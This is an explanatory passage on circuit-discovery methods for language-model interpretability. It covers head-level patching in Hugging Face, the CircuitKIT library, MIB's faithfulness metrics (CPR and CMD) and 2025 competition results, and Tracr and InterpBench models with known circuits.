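Hugging Face's attention modules return the combined output of all heads, so a hook on the module can't replace one head's contribution. The researcher has to attach a pre-hook to the matrix that combines the heads. In Llama-3.1 8B, that matrix's input has a separate block of 128 numbers for each head. TransformerLens provides a named hook point for this input, which is one reason people use it.

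Researchers need ordinary attention code, which Hugging Face calls "eager", to read or replace a head's attention weights. Eager code computes the full table of weights that each head gives to earlier tokens. Fused code such as FlashAttention combines the steps into one GPU operation to save time and memory, and never stores that table, though researchers can still patch the head's output. TransformerLens' developers also recommend eager code for comparing implementations, because fused code can mask bugs.

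Fused code can also affect gradients. Bergson is a library that computes a separate gradient for each example. Bergson's *Numerical Stability* reports that some models give inconsistent gradients when several examples share a batch, traces this to fused attention code, and provides a test for it. Attribution patching also uses gradients for individual prompts, so it is worth comparing a few gradients from a batch with those from the same prompts run one at a time.

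Grouped-query attention makes it harder to patch the keys or values of a single head, because several heads share them. An attention head compares a query from the current token with keys from earlier tokens, then uses the resulting weights to mix vectors called values. Every head in GPT-2 has its own keys and values, but in Llama-3.1 8B, 32 heads share eight sets, so replacing one key changes four heads. To change the key for only one head, the software must first make a separate copy for it. Each head still has its own query and output, so researchers can patch one head's output as usual.

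### CircuitKIT

These libraries carry out interventions but leave the search for a circuit to the researcher. Code for circuit discovery usually comes with individual papers, in incompatible formats. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) introduces CircuitKIT, a library released in July that collects 13 discovery methods. Each method saves its result as a `CircuitScores` record, which contains the task, the model, the method and its settings, and a score for every component. A researcher can therefore switch methods without rewriting the code that evaluates the circuit or uses it to modify the model.

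CircuitKIT has 16 built-in tasks, one of which is only for evaluation. For other data, the researcher supplies a spreadsheet and templates that turn its columns into base and counterfactual prompts. By default, the software drops pairs with different token counts. It can also check beforehand whether the answers are single tokens and whether the model gets enough of them right. If there are no counterfactuals, it can generate some, for example by replacing a name with another of the same type. The software may find nothing to change in prompts about safety, so Seth and colleagues recommend writing those counterfactuals by hand.

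Six of the 13 methods have passed tests on several model families. The other seven have been tested only on GPT-2 with indirect-object sentences. Seth and colleagues ran the six methods on the indirect-object task and compared each method's 15 highest-scoring components with 15 heads from the circuit that Wang and colleagues described. The table also gives the share of the logit difference that remained when they replaced everything outside the circuit, first with counterfactual values and then with zeros.

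| Method | How it scores components | Share kept, counterfactual values | Share kept, zeros | Known heads found | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | Attribution patching of connections | 1.00 | 0.88 | 9 | 66 |
| EAP-IG | The same, with gradients averaged along a straight line between the prompts | 1.00 | 0.70 | 9 | 87 |
| EAP-GP | The same, along a path adapted to the model | 1.00 | 0.22 | 10 | 140 |
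| ACDC | Removes connections one by one if the output barely changes | 0.21 | 0.04 | 2 | 3,322 |
| IBCircuit | Trains a mask that keeps as little of the model as possible | 0.49 | 0.71 | 5 | 63 |
| CD-T | Splits activations into relevant and irrelevant parts and follows both forward | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0 | 25 |

A shared format can put some methods at a disadvantage, which partly explains ACDC's poor result. ACDC selects connections and determines how many to keep, but the test required a fixed number of components. Seth and colleagues attribute its low scores to that conversion, so the table doesn't show that ACDC is a bad method. CD-T kept most of the behaviour without finding any of the known heads, mainly because it selected MLP layers.

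The circuits are large, which makes the high scores in the first numeric column less impressive. The tests remove only 30% of the components, leaving 371 of 528 in Llama-3.2 1B. Results also depend on the settings. In a sample run from the same paper, EAP-IG with default options on the same model and task scored 0.97 when counterfactual values replaced the removed components, but only 0.33 when zeros replaced them.

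In a second study, Seth and colleagues ran EAP-IG on six models from different families, with two tasks each. With counterfactual values, all 12 circuits kept at least 91% of the logit difference. When they repeated the search on different samples of prompts, the circuits' average overlap (shared components divided by all components in either circuit) was between 0.80 and 0.92. Two random selections of 70% of the components would have an overlap of about 0.54, so the method is more consistent than chance, but by less than it appears from the raw figures.

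Another study tested CircuitKIT's support for custom data with a file of 334 rows about harmful and harmless requests. The software kept 265 pairs and found a circuit in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct that reproduced 85% of the difference in the model's tendency to refuse. But when everything outside the circuit was set to zero, the circuit favoured complying with harmful requests.

Seth and colleagues also used circuits to decide which parts of a model to prune, compress or fine-tune. With 30% of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct removed, pruning guided by IBCircuit preserved 98.6% of the model's accuracy on a set of yes-or-no questions. EAP-IG preserved 57.1%, little better than random pruning at 51.9%, and a standard method that doesn't look for circuits did best, at 102.7%. Fine-tuning parameters chosen by circuit was no better on average than fine-tuning parameters chosen at random. Most of these experiments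 used a single random seed, so small differences between methods are weak evidence that one is better.

The studies show that the software runs on many models and that its methods often disagree, but they are weaker evidence that it implements each method correctly. A more direct test would be to run the original developers' code on the same prompts and compare the two sets of scores component by component. CircuitKIT still uses version 2 of TransformerLens, so its results depend on that version's rewritten models.

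Anyone can read the code, but the licence isn't open source. It allows free use for research, teaching, evaluation and audits. Commercial use requires a separate licence, and the terms forbid using the software to weaken the safety behaviour of deployed models.

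## How do benchmarks score a method that locates a circuit?

Methods for finding circuits usually give every component, or every connection between two components, an importance score, and then select a circuit from those with the highest scores. MIB's circuit track tests the result by running the language model with only the selected parts working normally. The track uses the benchmark's four ordinary language models and a fifth one with a known circuit.

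### From upload to faithfulness

Most methods in the track score the connections between components, called edges. Each component reads the sum of what earlier components wrote to the residual stream, so software can change one term of that sum for one later component. For example, head B can receive head A's counterfactual activation while all other components still receive A's base activation. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges if the query, key and value inputs of each head count separately. Llama-3.1 8B has about 1.6 million if they are counted the same way, with separate keys and values for every head.

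For each model and task, the 2025 competition rules in BlackboxNLP's *Shared Task* (2025) let a team submit either one file with an importance score for every edge or component, or nine files that each list the members of one circuit. The nine circuits may contain at most 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of the edges, or 32 to about 16,000 edges in GPT-2 small. If the team uploads scores, the organisers build the nine circuits from them.

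The organisers then run the circuits on the private test set. Each team may submit twice a week, which makes it hard to tune a method to the private prompts by trial and error. For each circuit *C*, the evaluation needs three average logit differences:

1. *m*(*N*), from the full model on the base prompts.
2. *m*(∅), from the "empty" circuit, in which every edge carries its counterfactual activation.
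3. *m*(*C*), from a run on the base prompts in which only the edges outside the circuit carry counterfactual activations.

The faithfulness of the circuit is

*f*(*C*) = (*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)) / (*m*(*N*) − *m*(∅))

This is the same calculation as the normalised effect of a single patch, but applied to a whole circuit. With the earlier invented logit differences of 3 and −3 for the two prompts, a circuit with a logit difference of 1.8 would have a faithfulness of 4.8 / 6 = 0.8. Faithfulness can exceed 1 when the circuit leaves out heads that work against the right answer. For example, a logit difference of 4.2 would give a faithfulness of 1.2.

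### Two scores for a series of circuits

Faithfulness describes one circuit, but a method produces a different circuit for every size limit. MIB therefore plots *f* against *k*, the share of the model's edges in the circuit, and summarises the curve in two ways. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and 0 is best:

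CPR = ∫ *f*(*C*ₖ) d*k*

CMD = ∫ |1 − *f*(*C*ₖ)| d*k*

Both integrals run from *k* = 0 to *k* = 1. MIB approximates them from the sizes it measures. Here is an invented example with four sizes:

| Share of edges | Faithfulness | Distance from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

The trapezoidal rule multiplies the width of each interval by the average of the values at its two ends:

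CPR = 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 1.1 = 0.99

CMD = 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.19

A method whose circuits matched the model at every size would have a CPR of 1 and a CMD of 0. The CPR in the example is almost exactly 1 even though one of the two partial circuits falls short of the model by 0.2 and the other overshoots it by 0.2. These errors cancel in CPR but add up in CMD.

CPR has no upper limit, so a method can raise it by leaving out everything that works against the right answer. Arad and colleagues suggest using CPR to look for the parts that make a model good at a task, and CMD to explain all of its behaviour, including its failures. The two scores describe different sets of circuits, because MIB's code builds separate circuits for each. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) reports that the code ranks edges by their signed importance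 for CPR and by the absolute value for CMD. This explains how one competition entry could have a CPR of 2.43 and a CMD of 0.03 on the same task. For a single series of circuits, CMD can't be smaller than the distance between CPR and 1, which here is 1.43.

Small circuits have little influence on either score. The circuit sizes are spaced roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, but the area is measured on a linear one. By the trapezoidal rule, the five smallest circuits, with up to 2% of the edges, therefore determine about 3.5% of the result. In GPT-2 small, 2% is 650 edges, more than most people would want to read through. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, criticise this weighting and propose a circuit recognition score, which uses a logarithmic scale. They show two faithfulness curves for subject-verb agreement in Qwen3-1.7B, one that rises early and one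 that rises late and then overshoots. The late curve scores better on both CPR and CMD.

#### Counting edges when a method selects something else

Some methods select whole components or single numbers in a vector instead of edges. To put them all on the same horizontal axis, MIB uses a weighted edge count:

|*C*| = Σ |*N*ᵤ ∩ *N*꜀| / |*N*ᵤ|

The sum runs over all edges (*u*, *v*) in the circuit. *N*ᵤ is the set of numbers in the output of component *u*, and *N*꜀ is the set of numbers that the circuit includes. Each edge counts as the fraction of *u*'s output that the circuit includes, so it counts as 1 if the circuit includes all of the output and 0.25 if it includes a quarter. Dividing the total by the number of edges in the model gives the share *k*.

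A head in the first layer of GPT-2 small has 409 outgoing edges, because almost everything after it can receive its output. Including the whole head in a circuit therefore adds 1.3% of the model's edges. If the circuit includes only 192 of the 768 numbers in the head's output, the count falls to about 102 edges. A method that scores edges can keep only the few that matter, which helps to explain why Mueller and colleagues found that edge-level circuits generally score better than component-level ones.

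### The methods compared

**Exact edge patching** applies activation patching to one edge at a time. On GPT-2 small, this requires more than 32,000 runs for each pair of prompts.

**Edge attribution patching (EAP)** is attribution patching applied to edges, so it estimates all these effects at once.

**EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG)** averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts:

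estimated effect = *δ* · average of ∇*M*(*a* + *tδ*), for several values of *t* from 0 to 1

In the earlier example, where a patch moved one number from 1 to 4, attribution patching estimated an effect of 1.5 instead of 4.5. Suppose the slope rises steadily from 0.5 at 1 to 2.5 at 4. The slopes at 1, 2.5 and 4 are 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5. Their average is 1.5, so the new estimate is 3 × 1.5 = 4.5. In real models the slope changes less regularly, so some error remains.

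EAP-IG has two versions. The *inputs* version blends the input vectors of the two prompts in several proportions, runs the model on each blend and averages the gradients. The *activations* version blends the component's activations on the two prompts. The inputs version needs several times as many passes as EAP, but the number doesn't depend on how many edges the model has.

**Information flow routes** score an edge by how much it contributes to the sum that the receiving component reads. The scores of all edges into a component add up to 1. A large contribution doesn't necessarily help the model choose between Mary and John. In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested the method and found that it did clearly worse than EAP-IG.

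**Learned masks** turn the selection into a training problem. Each edge gets an adjustable number *z* between 0 and 1, and the receiving component reads

*z* × base activation + (1 − *z*) × counterfactual activation

Training changes the masks but not the model. It pushes the output towards that of the full model and as many masks as possible towards 0. Because all masks act at once, the method can account for edges that matter only in combination. Edge pruning, one such method, samples *z* from a distribution that extends slightly beyond 0 and 1, then clips values outside that range, so many masks end up at exactly 0 or 1. UGS, another such method, also performed well in MIB.

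**Random circuits** show what a useless method would score. If faithfulness were 0 for circuits of every size up to 50%, and 1 only for the whole model, the trapezoidal rule would give a CMD of 0.75 and a CPR of 0.25. Random circuits in the four ordinary models had CMDs between 0.68 and 0.75.

### Results on ordinary language models

The table gives the scores that Arad and colleagues list for the main gradient-based methods, all with counterfactual values. The arithmetic row averages the scores for addition and subtraction.

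| Task | Model | CMD: EAP | CMD: EAP-IG-inputs | CMD: EAP-IG-activations | CPR: EAP | CPR: EAP-IG-inputs | CPR: EAP-IG-activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | GPT-2 small | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 1.20 | 1.85 | 1.82 |
| Indirect objects | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.26 | 1.63 | 1.63 |
| Indirect objects | Gemma-2 2B | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 1.29 | 3.20 | 2.07 |
| Indirect objects | Llama-3.1 8B | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.85 | 2.08 | 1.60 |
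| Arithmetic | Llama-3.1 8B | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Multiple choice | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 1.16 | 0.77 |
| Multiple choice | Gemma-2 2B | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 1.49 | 1.64 | 1.57 |
| Multiple choice | Llama-3.1 8B | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 0.79 |
| ARC Easy | Gemma-2 2B | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 1.08 | 1.53 | 1.70 |
| ARC Easy | Llama-3.1 8B | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 1.04 | 0.71 |
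| ARC Challenge | Llama-3.1 8B | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.63 |

Averaging gradients over blended inputs clearly helps with CPR, where EAP-IG-inputs beat EAP in all eleven rows. On CMD, it was better in four rows, equal in four and worse in three. The usual claim that integrated gradients improve attribution patching is therefore better supported for finding parts that favour the right answer than for reproducing the model's behaviour. The activations version of EAP-IG did badly on ARC in Llama, with a CMD of 0.30 on the Easy set against 0.11 for the other two methods.

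All these methods do far better than random selection. On indirect objects and arithmetic, the best CMD for each model is between 0.00 and 0.03, which leaves a new method little room to improve on them. On ARC Challenge, the best of the three is still at 0.18.

The CPR for Gemma on indirect objects means that the circuits moved the logit difference 3.2 times as far as the full model did, averaged over all circuit sizes. Such circuits contain components that promote the right name, but they describe Gemma's behavior poorly.

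Scoring whole components was often no better than chance. Attribution patching of components had a CPR of 0.26 to 0.30 on the indirect-object task in all four models, close to the 0.25 of a useless method. On multiple choice, however, scoring components with integrated gradients gave the highest CPR of MIB's own methods in both Gemma (1.71) and Llama (1.87), compared with 1.64 and 1.05 for the edge scores of EAP-IG-inputs.

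### Why exact patching can lose to its own approximation

EAP-IG-inputs sometimes had a higher CPR than exact patching, even though EAP and EAP-IG only estimate the effects of exact patches. In Qwen, EAP-IG-inputs scored higher on both indirect objects (1.63 against 1.21) and multiple choice (1.16 against 0.85). Exact patching scored higher on indirect objects in GPT-2 small (2.30 against 1.85).

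Part of the reason is that MIB ran exact patching on fewer examples because it is so slow, which makes the method's scores depend more on which prompts were sampled.

The other reason would remain even with unlimited computing time. An exact patch measures the effect of one edge while all other edges work normally, but the benchmark tests a circuit by replacing thousands of edges at once. The two can give different results if one component can take over from another. GPT-2 small, for example, has backup name movers, which become active when the primary ones stop working. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured an effect of only 0.14 for the primary name movers and 0.74 for the backups. When they fixed downstream components at their values from the base prompt, so that these couldn't compensate for the patch, the primary name movers had an effect of 1.16 and the backups 0.60. A method that scores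 parts by ordinary patches would therefore rank the primary heads too low, even if it measured each effect exactly.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues built JuntaLearner around this idea. It patches sets of attention heads together, fixes some downstream heads, and learns which sets have the largest effect. The sets start large and shrink during training. On MIB's public test data, a single run without tuning had better CMD scores than the published circuits of Matryoshka Attribution, another recent method.

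Compute limits which methods researchers can use on larger models. Llama-3.1 8B has 49 times as many edges as GPT-2 small, and each run takes much longer, so exact edge patching is impractical for most researchers. Arad and colleagues list scores for it only on GPT-2 and Qwen. They also list scores only on those two models for optimal ablation, which replaces activations with constants tuned to do as little damage as possible. Learned masks don't require a separate run for each edge, but they need a training run for every model and task.

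### The 2025 competition

Three teams entered eight methods in the circuit track of the BlackboxNLP 2025 shared task. Entries had to cover at least two models but didn't have to cover every combination of model and task.

#### Combining several methods

Mondorf and colleagues tested whether combining several methods works better than using one. Their *parallel* ensemble averages the scores that EAP and the two versions of EAP-IG give each edge. Averaging worked better than taking the maximum, which roughly keeps edges that at least one method selects, or the minimum, which keeps those that all methods select.

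The *sequential* ensemble scores edges with EAP-IG-inputs, a fast method, then runs edge pruning, a slower one, starting with masks that favour the high-scoring edges. Edge pruning trains these masks for 1,000 steps. A mask shows how important an edge is but not whether it helps or harms the right answer, so the ensemble takes the sign from either the original EAP-IG score or a gradient. The *hybrid* ensemble averages all four sets of scores.

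#### Keeping edges with a stable sign

Nikankin and colleagues kept the EAP-IG scores but selected edges differently. They noticed that the sign of some scores depends on the sample of prompts. Over ten samples, 9.1% of the edges in GPT-2 on indirect objects and 6.5% in Qwen on multiple choice had both positive and negative scores. They therefore drew ten new samples from the training data, with replacement, computed the scores on each, and kept only edges whose confidence interval lay on one side of zero. These intervals are too narrow for the stated 95% level, so the filter keeps more edges than it would with correct intervals. The formula divides the spread between resamples by √10, but that spread is already an estimate of the standard error.

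They also reserve a fixed proportion of the circuit for edges with positive scores, then fill the rest with the edges whose scores are largest in absolute value. MIB selects edges greedily, starting at the output and working backwards one edge at a time. They replace this with integer linear programming, which finds the connected set of edges with the highest total score for a given size.

On the validation data, the sign filter raised CPR in all six combinations the team tested. CMD improved from 0.056 to 0.035 in Gemma on indirect objects, but worsened from 0.025 to 0.285 in Qwen. In early experiments, integer programming reached much higher total scores than greedy selection but barely improved faithfulness. The team concludes that the scores are now the weak point. This fits the problem of backup heads, since no way of adding up single-edge scores can recover an effect that appears only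 when several edges change together.

#### Scoring paths

Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *IPE*, score entire paths from the input to the output. An ordinary edge patch affects every path that runs through the edge, while their method changes what passes along a single path. It did well on the indirect object task in GPT-2, with a CPR of 2.24 and a CMD of 0.02. In Qwen, its CPR was only 0.35 on the same task and 0.45 on multiple choice, not far above chance.

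#### Did the entries beat the baseline?

Arad and colleagues conclude that the entries match or exceed the strongest baselines. They present all scores as results on the private test sets. But for the three combinations of task and model that Mondorf and colleagues also report, the EAP-IG-inputs scores are those MIB's developers had published for the public sets. Mondorf and colleagues give separate private scores for this baseline, which the following table uses. Each cell lists the scores for indirect objects in GPT-2, indirect objects in Qwen, and multiple choice in Qwen.

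| Method | CPR, private test sets | CMD, private test sets |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG-inputs (baseline) | 1.89 / 1.73 / 1.15 | 0.02 / 0.01 / 0.05 |
| Parallel ensemble | 2.11 / 1.88 / 0.79 | 0.02 / 0.02 / 0.07 |
| Sequential ensemble | 2.37 / 1.71 / 1.16 | 0.03 / 0.02 / 0.07 |
| Hybrid ensemble | 2.43 / 1.88 / 1.19 | 0.03 / 0.02 / 0.04 |
| Stable signs, positive share and integer programming | 1.89 / 1.71 / 1.04 | 0.02 / 0.01 / 0.08 |

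On equal terms, the hybrid ensemble is the only entry in the table that beat the baseline on all three combinations, and it did so only on CPR. Its average CPR was 1.83, against the baseline's 1.59, with most of the gain on GPT-2. Its average CMD was the same as the baseline's, 0.03. This may be because the team tuned edge pruning by minimising CMD minus CPR. CPR varies by whole points and CMD by hundredths, so the choice of settings depended almost entirely on CPR.

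The entry from Nikankin and colleagues doesn't improve on the baseline in any of these columns. It covers nine of the eleven combinations, more than any other entry, and some of its remaining scores look better than the baseline's. In Llama on indirect objects, for example, its CPR was 2.39, compared with 2.08 for the baseline. But that baseline score probably comes from the public test set too, so part of the difference may be due to the prompts. In Llama on multiple choice, its CMD was 0.45, far worse than the baseline's 0.14.

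Differences between implementations were sometimes larger than the gains from new methods. With MIB's greedy selection, Nikankin and colleagues measured a CPR of 2.49 for GPT-2 on the public indirect-object test set, where the published EAP-IG-inputs score is 1.85. Their own method raised this to 2.51. Mondorf and colleagues also say they couldn't precisely reproduce the published baselines. A comparison is convincing only if the same team runs both methods with the same code on the same prompts.

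Each of the other two teams submitted scores for only three combinations. Arad and colleagues warn against reading the gaps as a sign that a method is slow, because a team may have lacked memory or GPU time before the deadline. They didn't compare how much compute the methods use, although this must differ widely. EAP-IG-inputs needs a handful of passes per pair of prompts. The hybrid ensemble needs three sets of attribution scores, 1,000 training steps and a search over ten settings for each combination. Integer programming becomes slow as the number of edges grows, and Nikankin and colleagues left Llama out of the experiments in their paper. Someone with a fixed amount of compute might get better results by running the baseline on more prompts, but the competition didn't test this.

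### Scores published since the competition

mib-bench's *leaderboard* stayed open after the competition, but several later methods have published their MIB scores in papers. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) tests RelP, which changes the rules of the backward pass to get better attributions than ordinary gradients give. Averaged over three random seeds, it had the best CMD on three of the five tasks in Llama-3.1 and the second-best on the other two. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) reports scores comparable to those of EAP and EAP-IG on three tasks and four model families.

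The RelP comparison takes its baseline scores from the MIB paper instead of rerunning those methods. Baseline scores differed so much between teams in 2025 that a small lead over copied scores is weak evidence of progress. The private test set offers a fairer comparison if the organisers also run the baselines on it.

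## Can methods be tested on a model whose mechanism is known in advance?

Researchers can check a method's edges one by one on a model they have built around an algorithm of their choice, because they have a list of the correct edges, which nobody has for GPT-2 or Llama. They can build such a model by writing its weights directly or by training a transformer to follow a given circuit.

### Compiling a program into weights

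Tracr (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) is a compiler from Google DeepMind that turns a short program into a working transformer by writing the weights directly. The programs use RASP, a small language that Weiss and colleagues designed in 2021 to describe what transformers compute. Its *elementwise* operations change the value at each position separately, much as an MLP layer does. Its *select-aggregate* operations select other positions for each position and average their values, much as an attention head does.

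The main example, called `frac_prevs`, computes what fraction of the tokens so far are "x":

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The line for `is_x` marks every "x" with a 1. The line for `prevs` lets each position select itself and everything before it, and the last line averages the marks over the selected positions. On the input "x a c x", the program produces these values:

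| Token | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| `is_x` | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Selected positions | 0 | 0–1 | 0–2 | 0–3 |
| `frac_prevs` | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Tracr compiles the program in six steps:

1. It draws a graph of the program, with one node for each operation.
2. It works out which values each node can take. The list is finite because the vocabulary and the maximum input length are fixed.
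3. It translates each elementwise operation into an MLP and each select-aggregate operation into an attention head.
4. It assigns these parts to layers, so that each value is ready before a later part needs it.
5. It gives every variable its own dimensions in the residual stream and stacks the layers.
6. It writes out the weight matrices.

The compiled `frac_prevs` model has two attention layers and two MLP layers. The first attention layer does nothing and is there only because the architecture has to start with one. The first MLP layer looks up each token in a table and writes `is_x` into one dimension of the residual stream. A head in the second attention layer gives equal weight to all selected positions and almost none to the others. At the final "x", it gives each of the four tokens a weight of 1/4, so it writes (1 + 0 + 0 + 1) / 4 = 1/2 into the dimension for `frac_prevs`. The last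 MLP layer does nothing.

To sort numbers, the model finds each number's place by counting how many others are smaller. An attention head can only compute averages, so Tracr gets the count by using the marker that opens every input. The head attends to the marker and to the *w* smaller numbers, and reads a value of 1 from the marker and 0 from everything else. Its output is therefore 1/(1 + *w*), which an MLP layer converts back into *w*. If the input is 3, 1, 2, the output for the 3 is 1/3, so *w* is 2, and a head in the next layer moves the 3 to the last place (position 2, counting from 0).

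### Why compiled models are unlike trained ones

A researcher can read the mechanism of a compiled model from its activations, because each variable has labelled dimensions that nothing else uses. Trained models appear to pack many variables into overlapping directions, which researchers call superposition. Most weights in a Tracr model are zero, its heads either select a token or ignore it, and it has no layer normalisation, the rescaling step found in most language models. RASP also can't express a component that makes one answer somewhat more likely, as the name movers in GPT-2 do. A discovery method could do well on such a model by exploiting these simplifications.

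Lindner and colleagues tried to make the compiled models more realistic by compressing the residual stream. They froze the weights and trained a single matrix that maps the stream into fewer dimensions. The `frac_prevs` model worked as well with 6 dimensions as it had with 14. The compressed sorting model still sorted almost perfectly, but it no longer fully matched its program, even though only one matrix had been trained. The average cosine similarity between its layer outputs and the original ones stayed around 0.8, where 1 would be a match. The compiled model stored each target position by switching on one of several dimensions, while the compressed model seemed to store it as the size of a single number.

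### Training a transformer to follow a circuit

*InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) trains a new transformer from scratch to imitate the compiled model. Its method builds on interchange intervention training, which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2022. The researcher chooses which component of the new transformer corresponds to each component of the compiled model. During training, the same patch is applied to both models, and the new one learns to match the compiled model's output.

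In the `frac_prevs` example again, the base prompt could be "x a c x" and the counterfactual "a a c x". In the compiled model, patching the MLP that computes `is_x` changes the marks from 1, 0, 0, 1 to 0, 0, 0, 1, so the output at the last position falls from 1/2 to 1/4. The new transformer is trained to output 1/4 too when its own MLP in that layer receives the counterfactual activation.

This doesn't stop other components from interfering. Suppose one spare head adds a number to the output and another subtracts the same number. The model gives the right answers and passes every test on the chosen components, but patching one of the spare heads changes the output. Gupta and colleagues therefore also patch the spare components, and penalise any change. They call the result strict interchange intervention training, or SIIT. It has three loss terms:

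- interchange loss = Loss(*H*(*b*, *V* ← *s*), *T*(*b*, *V*′ ← *s*))
- strictness loss = Loss(*y*, *T*(*b*, *U* ← *s*))
- behaviour loss = Loss(*y*, *T*(*b*))

*H* is the compiled model, *T* is the new transformer, *b* is the base prompt, *s* is the counterfactual prompt and *y* is the right output for *b*. The arrow means that a component receives its activation from *s*. *V* is a component of the compiled model, *V*′ is its counterpart in the new transformer, and *U* is a component with no counterpart. The loss is cross-entropy for categorical outputs and squared error for numerical outputs.

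The interchange and behaviour losses each have a weight of 1, while the weight of the strictness loss varies by task from 0.4 to 10. Gupta and colleagues trained the 16 main models until all interventions on the validation data gave the intended output, which usually took one to eight hours on a single GPU.

The new transformers have up to four heads per layer, while the compiled ones usually have one or two, so some heads are left over as decoys. Each head of the compiled model corresponds to a randomly chosen head in the same layer of the new one. The residual stream is as wide as all the heads combined, and the MLP layers are four times as wide as the residual stream.

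### What InterpBench contains

The latest version of *InterpBench* has 86 models, up from 17 in an earlier version. Tracr programs are the source of 85 of the 86. GPT-4 wrote 26 of these programs from a few examples, and the other 59 come from a collection called TracrBench. The remaining model identifies indirect objects. It has 6 layers with 4 heads each and follows a simplified version of the circuit from GPT-2 small. The simplified circuit has one head to detect the repeated name, one to pass on its position and one to raise the logits of the other names. In the new transformer, each of these roles is assigned to a whole layer.

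Each model comes in its own folder on Hugging Face:

| File | Content |
|---|---|
| `ll_model.pth` | The weights |
| `ll_model_cfg.pkl` | The architecture, in a form that TransformerLens can load |
| `meta.json` | The training settings |
| `edges.pkl` | The answer key, a list of all edges in the circuit |

The models have a CC-BY licence and the code has an MIT licence, so anyone can reuse them or train new ones.

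Many of the circuits are very small. Dozens of the TracrBench programs apply one function to each number, such as a square root or a cosine, which Tracr can do with a single MLP. The reported effects suggest that eight of the 16 main models have only one component in their circuit. Tests on such models reveal little about how well a method traces connections, although a method can still fail them by selecting decoys.

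### Does the model use the intended circuit?

To check, Gupta and colleagues patched each component with its value from another input and counted how often the output changed. In 11 of the 16 main models, patching any component of the circuit changed the output every time. Patching a component outside the circuit changed it at most 9% of the time, and in most models never did. In models trained without the strictness loss, many components outside the circuit had large effects.

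The same test shows why a circuit found by hand in a trained model is a poor standard for judging interpretability methods. In GPT-2 small, patching a component of the published indirect-object circuit changed the output 2.8% of the time on average, compared with 0.9% for a component outside it. Some components outside the circuit had larger effects than some inside it.

Gupta and colleagues repeated the test on their own models, using averages and zeros as replacement values. Averages gave the same clear separation, but zeros didn't. In the model that compares open and closed tokens, half of the components outside the circuit changed the output at least 75% of the time when set to zero. This is partly because the strictness loss allows a spare component to add a constant to the output. Patching replaces that constant with the same value, so it has no effect, while zeroing removes it. Gupta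 and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits may not be entirely true, but point out that zeroing is widely considered unreliable.

Replacing all the spare components at once is a harder test. When they were replaced with average values, the classification models were still right between 63% and 100% of the time. The model for `frac_prevs` got no answers right to within 0.05. It got 84% right to within 0.25, but that is a very generous tolerance for a fraction between 0 and 1. Gupta and colleagues expect some damage from such a drastic intervention. However, training had patched only one spare component at a time, so it couldn't penalise spare components that matter only together. For the 69 models added later, the training code patches a random half of the spare components at once, which discourages them from acting as backups.

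### Do the weights resemble trained ones?

Gupta and colleagues compared their models with transformers trained normally on the same tasks. For `frac_prevs`, they compared the distribution of weights in one MLP matrix with the normally trained model's. The KL divergence was 0.16 for the SIIT model and 6.87 for the compiled one. A weight distribution shows which values occur but not how they are arranged, so two models could match closely and still work differently.

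They also made a comparison more relevant to circuit discovery, running ACDC at several thresholds on each type of model and measuring how accuracy changed as it removed more edges. Averaged over five tasks, the correlation with the ordinary model was 0.80 for SIIT models and 0.57 for compiled ones. It was slightly higher, at 0.86, for models trained without the strictness loss, so making the known mechanism cleaner may make a model slightly less realistic.

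### Which methods found the right edges?

When the correct circuit is known, a benchmark can score a method by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of correct edges selected against the share of wrong edges selected as the method adds edges to its circuit. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct edge scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. For example, if two correct edges score 0.9 and 0.4, and three wrong ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the correct edge scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A perfect ranking scores 1, and random rankings average 0.5.

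Gupta and colleagues tested five methods on the 16 main models, and ACDC did best overall. The table compares it with the others. The last column is the probability that ACDC has the higher AUROC when one score is drawn at random for each method.

| Method | p-value of the difference | Probability that ACDC scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.00006 | 0.91 |
| Subnetwork probing (learned masks) on components | 0.0004 | 0.74 |
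| Subnetwork probing on edges | 0.03 | 0.54 |
| EAP-IG | 0.10 | 0.56 |

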